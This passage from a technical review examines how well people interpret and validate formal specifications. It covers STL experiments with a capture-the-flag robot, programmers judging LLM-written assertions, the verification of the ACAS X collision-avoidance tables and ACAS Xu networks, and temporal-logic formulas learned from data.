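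These tools replace the hardest task in Greenman's survey with one much like the easiest. But the traces they show depend on the candidates. If every candidate allows the robot to keep driving after it arrives, the candidates don't differ on that behaviour, and the user may never see a trace that shows it.

### From students to engineers

Greenman and colleagues defend their use of students by arguing that students are the next generation of software professionals. Many of their participants already had work experience, and quite a few had job offers. Their comparison with researchers is more informative. The researchers made mostly the same kinds of mistakes, but about 60% as often when translating in either direction. Vinter's participants, most of whom weren't students, also made systematic errors after years of using Z. So experiments on students probably identify the mistakes engineers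 make, but exaggerate how often experienced users make them.

Engineers' work is easier than the students' tasks in some ways, because engineers can run a model checker, ask a colleague and come back to a formula the next day. But a tool doesn't always expose a misreading. Greenman and colleagues point out that a model checker finds no counterexample if the system and the formula contain the same mistake. Industrial specifications can also be hundreds of pages long, and Zimmerman and colleagues expect macros and internal events to matter more at that size. Their experiment used only small specifications and still took students up to four hours.

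Almost all the reported scores also measure whether readers understood what a specification means, not whether they could judge if it was the right one. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer did ask students whether specifications matched English descriptions, but they mainly report which style the students preferred. In Zimmerman's experiment, the researchers expected knowledge of aircraft to help, but the aeronautics students took almost four hours and the computer scientists about three, with similar accuracy. The researchers never asked whether the speed modes made sense for an aircraft, which the aeronautics students might have judged better.

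## Experiments on validating a robot's plans from its specification

Participants in two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had to judge whether a robot's specification was good enough, as well as what it meant. They knew the robot's goal and had to decide whether obeying the specification would always achieve it.

### Twenty-five papers and no readers

Before the first experiment, Siu and colleagues looked for earlier tests of the claim that people can interpret temporal logic. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that humans can interpret formal specifications.

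| Question about each paper | Papers (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Does it cite social science that supports its way of making specifications interpretable? | 3 |
| Does it build that research into its method? | 0 |
| Did anybody other than the authors try to interpret the specifications? | 0 |

Researchers usually publish their formulas with English explanations that they write by hand. Siu and colleagues quote a formula for a robot in a search game with a dog, a cat and a mouse. It fills several lines and covers only some of the rules. The original paper includes an English version, but an operator whose robot has just learned a new formula doesn't have one.

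One search of one database can't cover the whole field, and an untested claim may still be true. Some newer papers involve outside readers but give them easier tasks. *SpecSyn* (2026) had 17 trained students rate how well program specifications helped them understand the code, which measures their impression rather than their accuracy. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw a decision tree and a situation from the game Ms. Pac-Man and had to work out which action the tree would give. They only had to follow one path through the tree, which is like checking a single trace.

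### Capture the flag

In Siu and colleagues' experiment, a blue agent on a grid must get a flag and carry it back to its home area while avoiding stationary red opponents. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification, and participants had to say whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.

Suppose the specification is

F[0,20] *flag* ∧ G[0,20] *clear*

where *flag* means that the agent is on the flag's square and *clear* means that it is not next to an opponent. In English, the agent reaches the flag within 20 steps and stays clear of opponents up to step 20. This sounds like a sensible way to play, but it allows the following plan:

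| Steps | What the agent does | *flag* | *clear* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | walks to the flag | no | yes |
| 12 | picks it up | yes | yes |
| 13–20 | starts walking home | no | yes |
| 21 | walks up to an opponent, who captures it | no | no |

The formula doesn't restrict step 21, so the plan satisfies it and loses. The agent could also stand on the flag's square forever. Both problems disappear if the specification is

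F[0,20](*flag* ∧ F[0,20] *home*) ∧ G[0,40] *clear*

The inner time limit starts when the agent reaches the flag, so the agent is home by step 40 at the latest and stays clear of opponents until then. But if the flag is 25 moves away, no plan can satisfy this formula. Participants therefore had three possible answers: the specification is valid, invalid because no plan satisfies it, or invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

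They saw some specifications as formulas, some as decision trees and some as indented English. The English version of the first formula would look something like this:

```
All of the following:
    At some point from step 0 to step 20, the agent is at the flag
    At every step from 0 to 20, the agent is clear of opponents
```

The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and people the researchers had contacted through formal methods groups. They learned the rules and the notation, practised on each format with feedback, and answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned 67 cents for each right answer, and the best participant got an extra $25.

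### Less accurate than always answering "valid"

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 questions right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy. Afterwards, participants tended to prefer the English version, and several praised it for spelling out what the symbols meant. With about 1,860 answers in total, the experiment would probably have revealed a large benefit from the English version, so the symbols probably weren't the main difficulty.

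Complexity had no significant effect either, although participants made slightly more errors on the longer and more deeply nested specifications. All the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. According to MIT News (2023), Siu compared them to a paragraph of text at most, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Whether the specification was valid mattered more. Siu and colleagues measured the size of this effect with Cohen's *d*, which divides an average difference by its standard deviation. Values of 0.8 or more conventionally count as large.

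| Specification | Result | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | more right answers than wrong ones | 0.82 |
| Allows blue to lose | more wrong answers than right ones | −1.12 |

The researchers call this affirmation bias, a tendency to accept the specification whether or not it is valid. They suspect that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. The first capture-the-flag formula would mislead such a reader, because an agent that fetches the flag and walks safely home also satisfies it. But people may instead have chosen "valid" whenever they were unsure, and the scores fit both explanations. Either way, the good results on valid specifications are weak evidence of understanding, because a reader who accepts everything gets all of those right.

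Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias in the answers that Greenman's group had collected about single LTL traces. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case but one, which involved traces that violated the formula.

### Confident experts

Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity explains only a small part of the variation. The researchers had first corrected the self-ratings of people who misunderstood the question, including some who thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic.

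After this correction, 13 people had a familiarity of at least 4 out of 5. They were very confident in their answers, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong ones. The other 49 were only very slightly more confident when they were right (*d* = 0.12). So in a review, a colleague would learn little from an expert's confidence about whether the expert was right.

Thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Also, people who use formal methods don't necessarily practise this kind of checking, since many write specifications and leave the search for violations to a tool.

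### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to construct plans themselves. This approach, called active learning, often improves results in science and engineering courses.

The game was simpler this time. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", and the specifications used words such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY instead of logic notation. But the specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols.

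The researchers divided participants into three groups. The control group just answered ten questions. The other two groups had to draw plans on the grid before answering. To answer "valid", they needed three plans that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they needed one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, a program rejected any plan that violated the specification.

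| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Plans without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Plans with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent and may not have improved their accuracy. A small improvement could have gone undetected, because only 13 to 15 people remained in each group after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. The exclusions also mean that the accuracy figures describe only people who kept trying.

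The overall average of 65% isn't comparable to the 45% in the first experiment, because the second experiment offered two answers instead of three, and even its control group scored 62%.

Without feedback, 34% of the plans people drew violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the specification. People who drew plans that satisfied the specification were more likely to answer correctly when it was valid, but more likely to answer incorrectly when it was invalid.

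The rules of the task may explain this reversal. An invalid specification can still allow many winning plans, so a careful participant could find three of them and wrongly answer "valid". A participant who misread the specification could draw a losing plan that it forbids and correctly answer "invalid", even though that plan is not evidence that the specification is invalid.

Whether the specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy in this experiment, so the affirmation bias from the first experiment did not reappear. Too much had changed between the two experiments to tell why. For example, having to draw a losing plan may have made people look for one, but this wouldn't explain the control group's results.

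A few participants worked out a better strategy. One wrote, "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This participant then checked whether the robot could also lose by failing to reach the goal in time. A model checker searches for counterexamples in this way, but few people seem to do it without prompting.

### New task, little practice and no tools

The participants were new to the task and had little training beyond a short introduction. Siu and colleagues accept this, and cite Vinter's finding that years of experience with formal methods predict accuracy better than the type of training does. But they reply that robot makers can't count on finding many users with such experience. Prasad and colleagues' online tutor could teach inexperienced users what the operators mean, but the English version in the first experiment already gave participants those meanings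 and didn't help significantly. Hurley and colleagues add that the benefits of active learning usually appear over a semester or longer, so a single session may have been too short.

The stakes were also low. A participant who approved a bad specification lost 67 cents or, in the second experiment, $2, whereas an engineer who does so may cause an accident. Fear of a loss can motivate people more than the prospect of a small gain, and Siu and colleagues suggest testing this. Half the specifications in the experiment were invalid, but a real reviewer may have seen many good ones from the same source and expect the next one to be good too, so the affirmation bias could be stronger in practice.

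The lack of tools is a more serious objection. Winning had an exact definition in both games, so a sensible engineer would have a program search for a losing plan instead of asking a person to do it by hand. Hurley and colleagues chose an exact goal because they needed to know the right answers, and they acknowledge that the task could count as verification. They argue that if people can't validate a specification against a simple goal, they will probably do worse with a vague one, such as watching out for nearby cyclists.

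However, a road safety expert who has seen many cyclists may notice a dangerous rule without considering every possible plan, just as people who had worked on collision avoidance for years found errors in the TCAS II tables. Hurley and colleagues would have liked participants who knew the domain. But their participants knew exactly what counted as winning, while real reviewers often have no such rules.

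The experiments are good evidence against the claim that people with little training can read a short STL specification and reliably tell whether it is safe. They are much weaker evidence about an engineer who knows the system and has a model checker. Siu told MIT News that the results are not a reason to give up on explaining systems through specifications. He objects to equating precise semantics with being interpretable to people.

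### Programmers and plausible assertions

Programmers in a recent experiment were also better at recognising correct specifications than incorrect ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, short functions with assertions that language models had written about the functions' results. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

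The hardest example was the function that returns the elements two lists have in common, which Lahiri also used. The wrong assertion for this function takes every element of the first list that also occurs in the second list and exactly once in the result, sorts these elements, and checks that they equal the result. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion rejects this because 1 occurs twice in the first list and it therefore expects [1, 1]. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% approved the correct one.

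Even the correct assertion would accept a function that always returns the empty list, like the one in Lahiri's example. Kaufman and colleagues therefore asked separately how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, these ratings correlated at only 0.18 with the share of bugs the assertion could catch.

English comments didn't help here either. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Neither general programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted accuracy.

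The task differs from capture the flag in that the incorrect assertions were too strict and rejected right answers, whereas most of the trouble in the first STL experiment came from specifications that were too permissive. The programmers could also compare each assertion with the code and its description. They still missed half of the errors, so having something to compare a specification with doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors.

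### Tasks that people do well

People do better when they can ask about one behaviour at a time. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that lets users search for video clips of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system turns these choices into a temporal logic formula. For example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts behind another car in lane 1, stops being behind a car at some point, and ends in lane 4.

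After about ten minutes of instruction, forty people without training in logic matched such queries with clips or descriptions. Each question had four options, and about 90% of the answers were right on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for the situation that made a faulty car start trying to hit other cars. Four of the eight who could search for clips identified it exactly, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection. The result is promising, but the group was very small. The system also searches only recorded behaviour, so finding no clips of a behaviour doesn't prove that the car never does it.

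*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) hides the formula from the user altogether. A language model translates the user's requirement into STL, and the system translates the formula back into English for the user to check. In one example, a projector room's blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The model first writes F[0,300] *closed*, which the system translates as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces F with G.

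Here users compare one English sentence with another, whereas in capture the flag they had to imagine all the plans that a specification allows. Real users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, and in at least 92.5% of sessions with the four strongest models. Experts judged 629 of 634 accepted formulas to be correct. But real users accepted only 202 formulas, so most of the 634 must have been approved by the language model that stood in for users in the main evaluation. The audit therefore can't show how often people approve a wrong formula. A faithful translation also wouldn't help a user who forgot a requirement, because an incomplete specification such as "Reach the flag within 20 steps and stay clear of opponents up to step 20" would come back unchanged.

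### Looking for the plan that loses

Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that they can't simply accept what they see. They also suggest presenting example plans next to each specification, and borrowing training methods from auditing, quality assurance and law, where people learn to look for ways around a rule. Hurley and colleagues would like to test whether lawyers or forensic accountants are better at this than experts in logic.

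Hurley and colleagues also suggest that a program could search for edge cases and show them to the reader. STL is convenient for this because it can measure how narrowly a plan satisfies a formula. If *d*(*t*) is the distance to the nearest opponent at step *t*, and the rule is that this distance must always be greater than 1 up to step 20, the margin is

min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 20 of (*d*(*t*) − 1)

A plan that gets no closer to an opponent than five squares has a margin of 4, while one that passes two squares from an opponent has a margin of 1. The program would show plans with small margins because they are the most likely to look wrong to someone who knows what the robot should do.

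For the first capture-the-flag formula, such a program might show an agent two squares from an opponent at step 20, and a reader might then ask what happens at step 21. But the margin does not depend on anything after step 20. A plan that keeps the agent five squares away until then and has it walk into an opponent at step 30 has a large margin, so its margin would not lead the program to show it.

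## ACAS X, a collision avoidance policy computed by optimisation

Engineers wrote every row of TCAS II's tables, so reviewers could object to a particular row. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers describe how aircraft tend to move and how bad various outcomes are, and a computer works out the best advisory for each situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos helped develop this method at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the FAA and explain it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012).

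The rules in TCAS II assume that pilots respond in a fixed way. In 2002, a crew over Überlingen in Germany received an advisory to climb but descended on the instructions of an air traffic controller. Their aircraft collided with another whose crew was following an advisory to descend. Engineers later added a fix for that situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that coping with varied pilot behaviour requires a new design.

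### Working backwards from the collision

Suppose an aircraft will pass an intruder in two time steps. Its state is its height relative to the intruder, measured in levels, and the number of steps left. If the two are at the same height when no steps are left, they collide, which carries a penalty of 100. Each step under an advisory carries a penalty of 2, because advisories disturb pilots.

Without an advisory, the aircraft has a 40% chance of moving up one level, a 40% chance of moving down one level, and a 20% chance of staying where it is. After "climb", it has a 90% chance of moving up one level and a 10% chance of staying where it is. "Descend" works the same way in the other direction.

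The computer starts with the last decision. If the aircraft is level with the intruder and has one step left, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while climbing costs 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. If it is one level above, doing nothing costs 40 and climbing only 2. The computer then uses these results for the earlier decision. With two steps left and the aircraft level with the intruder, the costs are:

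- no advisory: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4
- climb: 2 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 5

This procedure is called dynamic programming. The complete policy, with expected costs in brackets, is:

| Height relative to intruder | Two steps left | One step left |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | no advisory (0.8) | no advisory (0) |
| +1 | climb (2.2) | climb (2) |
| 0 | no advisory (4) | climb or descend (12) |
| −1 | descend (2.2) | descend (2) |
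| −2 | no advisory (0.8) | no advisory (0) |

In the middle row, the aircraft heading straight for the intruder gets no advisory at first because it will probably drift up or down on its own, and the system can then choose the better direction. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting has a penalty of 22 and climbing 14, so the system issues the advisory immediately. Every other advisory in the table stays the same.

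In 2012, the real calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. ACAS X checks this table once per second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it uses a probability distribution over the possible positions and speeds.

This is optimisation, not learning from data, although *ACAS X*, a description of the project by the computing centre MGHPCC, calls it machine learning. The engineers supply the probabilities and costs, and dynamic programming calculates the best policy for that model. But a reviewer faces much the same problem as with a learned policy, because nobody wrote the individual entries and each one depends on many others. For example, the 4 in the middle row depends on the 12 and the 2s in the next column.

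### Costs, plots and encounters

The costs are the shortest part of ACAS X to review. It has large costs for near mid-air collisions, small ones for advisories, and others for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. But even in the toy version, few people could tell from the numbers 100 and 2 that the system will wait when the aircraft are level. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017) that the relationship between the weights and actual safety is not straightforward. Their group had been the independent verification team for ACAS X since 2013. They also report that the system had no precisely stated requirements, only the informal goal of improving on TCAS in safety and alerting.

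Plots of the policy are easier to judge. Kochenderfer and colleagues plot the best advisory against relative altitude and time to a potential collision, for a highly simplified model. One plot has a notch where the system delays its advisory because the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, as in the toy table. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The same plot has no advisories in the last five seconds, because the model assumes that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. A reader alarmed by this would be right to question the assumption, and the model behind the real table allows for a wide range of delays.

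However, a plot shows only a small part of the policy. A later version of the table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of altitude, distance, speed, direction and previous advisory. A plot of altitude against distance would show 4,545 of them, so showing them all would take about 143 million plots.

Most of the review therefore concerned simulated encounters. The team replayed more than 100,000 encounters from radar recordings and generated others from statistical models of the airspace. Experts looked at the results, including individual encounters, and asked for changes such as fewer reversals. The engineers then adjusted the logic and reran the simulations, six times in all. In the final results, the risk of a near mid-air collision was a little over half the risk with TCAS, and there were 40% fewer alerts.

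In the simulations, ACAS X also issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, an increase of more than a third, because the model used for the optimisation did not include such approaches. The experts could see the increase in the totals without understanding any entry in the table. To fix such a problem, engineers have to change the model or a cost and recompute the table, which can also alter advisories that had drawn no complaints.

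### A readable program around an unreadable table

ACAS X also has a written specification for the manufacturers who build it. In *Using julia as a Specification Language*, a set of slides, Moss (2015) describes how Lincoln Laboratory produced it. Each page pairs an English explanation with a short program in Julia, a language for technical computing whose notation is close to ordinary mathematics. One function decides whether an intruder is close enough to count as nearby traffic. Simplified, it reads:

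```
nearby = distance <= D && height_difference < H &&
         (altitude_reported || bearing_valid)
```

A TCAS II reviewer would recognise these conditions, and could ask why an intruder that doesn't report its altitude needs a valid bearing. Because the text is a working program, the team could run it in simulations. On 512 processor cores, a compiled version took 34 minutes to simulate a million encounters, and a C++ version took 23. Moss considers Julia readable and unambiguous, but reports no test of how well manufacturers understood it.

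Readers can easily follow the steps around the table, such as converting positions into distances and combining estimates, because they are written in Julia. The choice between "climb" and "descend" still depends mainly on the numbers in the table. A manufacturer can follow the specification perfectly without knowing why an entry has its value.

The link between the specification and the finished product is fairly strong, because every manufacturer can install the same table and the project developed a test suite to show that an implementation matches the specification, according to the HCSS conference's *Semi-automated Test Case Generation for ACAS X Implementation Validation* (2019).

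### Regions where an advisory is safe

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives a safe region for each advisory, derived independently of the table, so reviewers can compare the two. The region contains the positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory always prevents a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

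Take an aircraft flying level that receives the advisory "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Assume that the pilot reacts immediately and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until reaching that rate. Let *n*(*t*) be the lowest height the aircraft could then have gained after *t* seconds. If a level intruder is *r* feet ahead and *h* feet higher, and the two are closing at *v* feet per second, the advisory is safe if at every future time *t*

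|r − vt| > 500 or h < n(t) − 100

The intruder must always be either far enough away horizontally or far enough below. Suppose both aircraft are at the same altitude and closing at 800 feet per second. The climbing aircraft needs about 5.55 seconds to gain 100 feet, and the intruder must still be more than 500 feet away at that point, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,940 feet away.

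Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near mid-air collision can happen in their model if every advisory is within its safe region. The proof leaves quantities such as the acceleration as symbols, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X. To compare the regions with the table, they rewrote the regions' definitions as formulas without "at every future time", so that a computer could check each entry by simple arithmetic. They derived these formulas by hand from the geometry. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a longer account of the work, argues that deriving the formulas by hand made them more readable than an algorithm's output would have been.

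A person can review the region's definition and its assumptions in a way they can't review the table. The most important assumptions are that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the other aircraft doesn't turn, and that the system knows all positions exactly. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions and reduced the manual work needed for the proofs. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) covers intruders whose pilots make their own decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) derives safe regions automatically, whereas the original proof took people hundreds of hours.

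### Fifteen billion disagreements

The 2015 comparison covered all 648.6 billion states in the table. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, the table's advisory was outside its safe region in 15.2 billion of them (2.3%) even though another advisory would have been safe. The remaining 97.7% include states in which no advisory met the conditions, so they aren't all safe.

In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away horizontally, descending at the same rate and closing horizontally at only 180 feet per second. If neither manoeuvres, they pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The aircraft levels off, the intruder descends towards it, and after 22 seconds they are 67 feet apart. People who inspected the table traced this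 mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the designers began improving. The designers' own simulations had independently exposed a similar case.

Many of the other disagreements were harmless. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, but the first analysis assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a second kind of region, in which a later advisory can still prevent the collision. This reduced the number of disagreements to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about pilots.

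Even a table without disagreements would not prove ACAS X safe, because the researchers checked only the states stored in the table and the system interpolates between them. Suppose two neighbouring states have these costs:

| | First state | Halfway | Second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| No advisory | 4 | 4 | 4 |

"No advisory" is the best choice halfway between the two states but not in either of them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

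Kouskoulas and colleagues later examined encounters in which both aircraft have ACAS X and manoeuvre. They checked 589,560 states and found 29,295 in which the advisories weren't guaranteed to be safe but others would have been. They then simulated these with the full system, and in 3,301 cases the advice created a near mid-air collision. In all 3,301, the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second, so they stayed close to each other for a long time. The designers had made a wrong assumption about how long such encounters can last.

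People can discuss an assumption like that, but a list of thousands of unsafe states is hard to use. The first complete run on an earlier version had returned so many unsafe states that the researchers struggled to characterise them.

### Forty-five networks and ten properties

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its table for horizontal manoeuvres takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, using its entries as training data. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes.

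Each network has 300 internal units. Its inputs are the distance ρ and direction θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (COC), and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed a tool that can prove statements about all the inputs in a given range, and used it to check ten properties. Two of them are:

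| | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| In English | If the intruder is distant and much slower, COC is never the worst advisory | If the intruder is directly ahead, COC is never the advisory given |
| Input condition | ρ ≥ a, own speed ≥ b, intruder's speed ≤ c | θ close to 0, with limits on the other inputs |
| Output condition | COC's score is not the highest | COC's score is not the lowest |

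The letters *a*, *b* and *c* stand for fixed numbers. Property 3 held for all 42 networks on which the researchers tested it. The tool found violations of Property 2 in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then decided that the violations were acceptable and the property was wrong, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

Even properties this short are easy to confuse. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as requiring that COC is not the *best* advisory. Taken literally, this would force an aircraft to turn away from a distant, much slower intruder.

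Katz and colleagues chose the properties themselves. They wanted to rule out unnecessary turns, inconsistent advisories within a region, and strong turns when a loss of vertical separation is still far off. They knew the system well, since their group included Kyle Julian, who had worked on compressing the table into networks, and Mykel Kochenderfer. They thank an FAA official for comments but don't describe any pilots reviewing the properties.

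The ten properties cover little of the networks' behaviour. Six apply to one network each, and all ten are limited to particular input ranges. None describes a whole encounter, so a network could satisfy every property and still steer an aircraft into a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with the safe regions to address this.

Checking one property did expose an error in a network. If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or give COC. The tool found an input for which the network did neither, contrary to the table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

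### Networks and tables in 2026

Tools have become much faster since then. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. The ten properties are still those of 2017, including the one that the researchers had decided the networks didn't need to satisfy. They are fine for comparing tools, but we learn nothing new about how an aircraft should behave from proving them faster.

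Proofs are also becoming easier to check independently. Katz and colleagues warned that their tool could not guarantee its results because of rounding errors, and hoped that future tools would produce proofs that another program could check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for making such proofs smaller and tests it on the same networks.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where its advisory is COC, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it requires a turn. A network that always answered COC would score 100% on the first group. Because COC covers much of the table, average agreement can be high even when a network performs poorly in the states that matter most. Some mismatches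 may be harmless, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, but the ten properties did little to reveal the problem.

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the tables without changing any of their advisories. They use binary decision diagrams, which are like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. Each of the five tables has nearly 90 million states, and one of the diagrams contains 483,638 questions. To check property 3 for a table, a program would collect the states in which the intruder is directly ahead and the advisory is COC. Any such state is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds for every state in the table.

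Nobody could read a flowchart with 483,638 questions, but its structure suggests that the time until loss of vertical separation has little influence on the advisory. The program that arranged the questions put those about this time last. The designers of the 45 networks had used the same time to divide the work among the networks.

Engineers can also keep the networks and correct them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that divides the possible inputs into boxes. If a verification tool cannot confirm that a network agrees with the table throughout a box, the system stores the table's entry for that box and uses it instead. The paper sets out an argument for certifying such a system and links its evidence to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming standard. The verification ensures that the hybrid matches the table, so the hybrid will reproduce any wrong advisory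 in the table.

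## Formulas, decision trees and programs obtained from learned policies

The researchers who checked the ACAS Xu networks wrote the ten properties themselves, but nobody has written properties for most learned policies. Some researchers therefore use algorithms that produce a formula, a decision tree or a short program from examples of behaviour, hoping that people can read the result and tools can check it.

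### Sorting recordings with questions

In *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic*, Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016) learn an STL formula from recordings already divided into two groups. In one example, each recording contains a ship's coordinates *x* and *y* over time. Normal ships sail straight into a harbour, while suspicious ones first veer towards an island, or approach other ships and turn back.

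The algorithm looks for a yes-or-no question that separates the two groups. The researchers fix the possible forms of the question, such as "Is *x* below a threshold at every moment in some interval?", and an optimiser chooses the threshold and the interval. Suppose there are five normal and five suspicious voyages, and the algorithm is comparing two questions:

| Question | Yes | No | Errors left |
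|---|---|---|---|
| Is *x* at most 20 at every moment from 200 to 300? | 4 normal | 1 normal, 5 suspicious | 1 |
| Is *y* above 22 at some moment from 0 to 100? | 5 normal, 3 suspicious | 2 suspicious | 3 |

The last column counts the voyages that would be mislabeled if every group got its majority label. The algorithm picks the question about *x*, then looks for another question to divide the mixed group. It stops when nearly all the voyages in a group have the same label, or when the tree reaches a maximum depth. Bombara and colleagues also give more weight to voyages that satisfy or violate a condition by a wide margin.

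Every path through the tree that ends in "normal" becomes part of the formula. If A is the condition on *x* and B is the condition tested next for ships that fail A, the formula is A ∨ (¬A ∧ B).

On 2,000 simulated voyages, two versions of the algorithm had average error rates of 0.4% and 0.7%. One of the formulas had a separate branch for normal ships that never reach the harbour. When the researchers read it and looked at the data, they found normal recordings that stop just after the ship has gone through the passage near the island. These were hard to see in a plot of the voyages, and the researchers probably wouldn't have noticed them if the classifier had been a neural network.

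The English summary of the same formula is less reliable. According to the summary, a normal ship's *y* never goes below 24.2. But the formula also accepts a ship that dips to 22 and then enters the harbour, because another condition, with a threshold of 19.62, makes an exception for it.

### Where 1.69 comes from

The formula beginning with G[470,491](*z* < 1.69), which Siu and colleagues quote, comes from Aasi, Vasile and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Temporal Logic Properties from Data using Boosted Decision Trees*. In full, it is

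(A ∧ B) ∨ (¬A ∧ C)

where

- A = G[470,491](*z* < 1.69)
- B = G[473,490](*v* ≥ 3.31)
- C = F[473,491](*y* < 10.54)

The data are 300 simulated drives, each with 500 samples. In each drive, a self-driving car is going uphill towards an unmarked crosswalk, and a car ahead of it in the next lane blocks its view. In half of the drives a pedestrian crosses, so the other car brakes. The self-driving car has to work out from the other car's movements whether somebody is crossing. *y* is the distance between the cars along the road, *z* is the difference in their elevation, and *v* is how much faster the self-driving car is moving than the other car.

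The formula classifies a drive as "pedestrian" in two cases. In the first, the height difference stays below 1.69 from sample 470 to 491 and the speed difference stays at 3.31 or more from sample 473 to 490. In the second, the height difference reaches 1.69 at some point and the cars come within 10.54 of each other. The paper's English explanation leaves out the second case.

Somebody who knows what the variables mean can see that this is roughly sensible. If the other car has stopped, the self-driving car catches up with it, so the distances shrink and the speed difference grows. But the details are odd. Here are three invented drives:

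| Highest *z* | Lowest *v* | Lowest *y* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 6.00 | 9.00 | pedestrian |
| 1.68 | 3.20 | 10.00 | no pedestrian |
| 1.70 | 3.20 | 10.00 | pedestrian |

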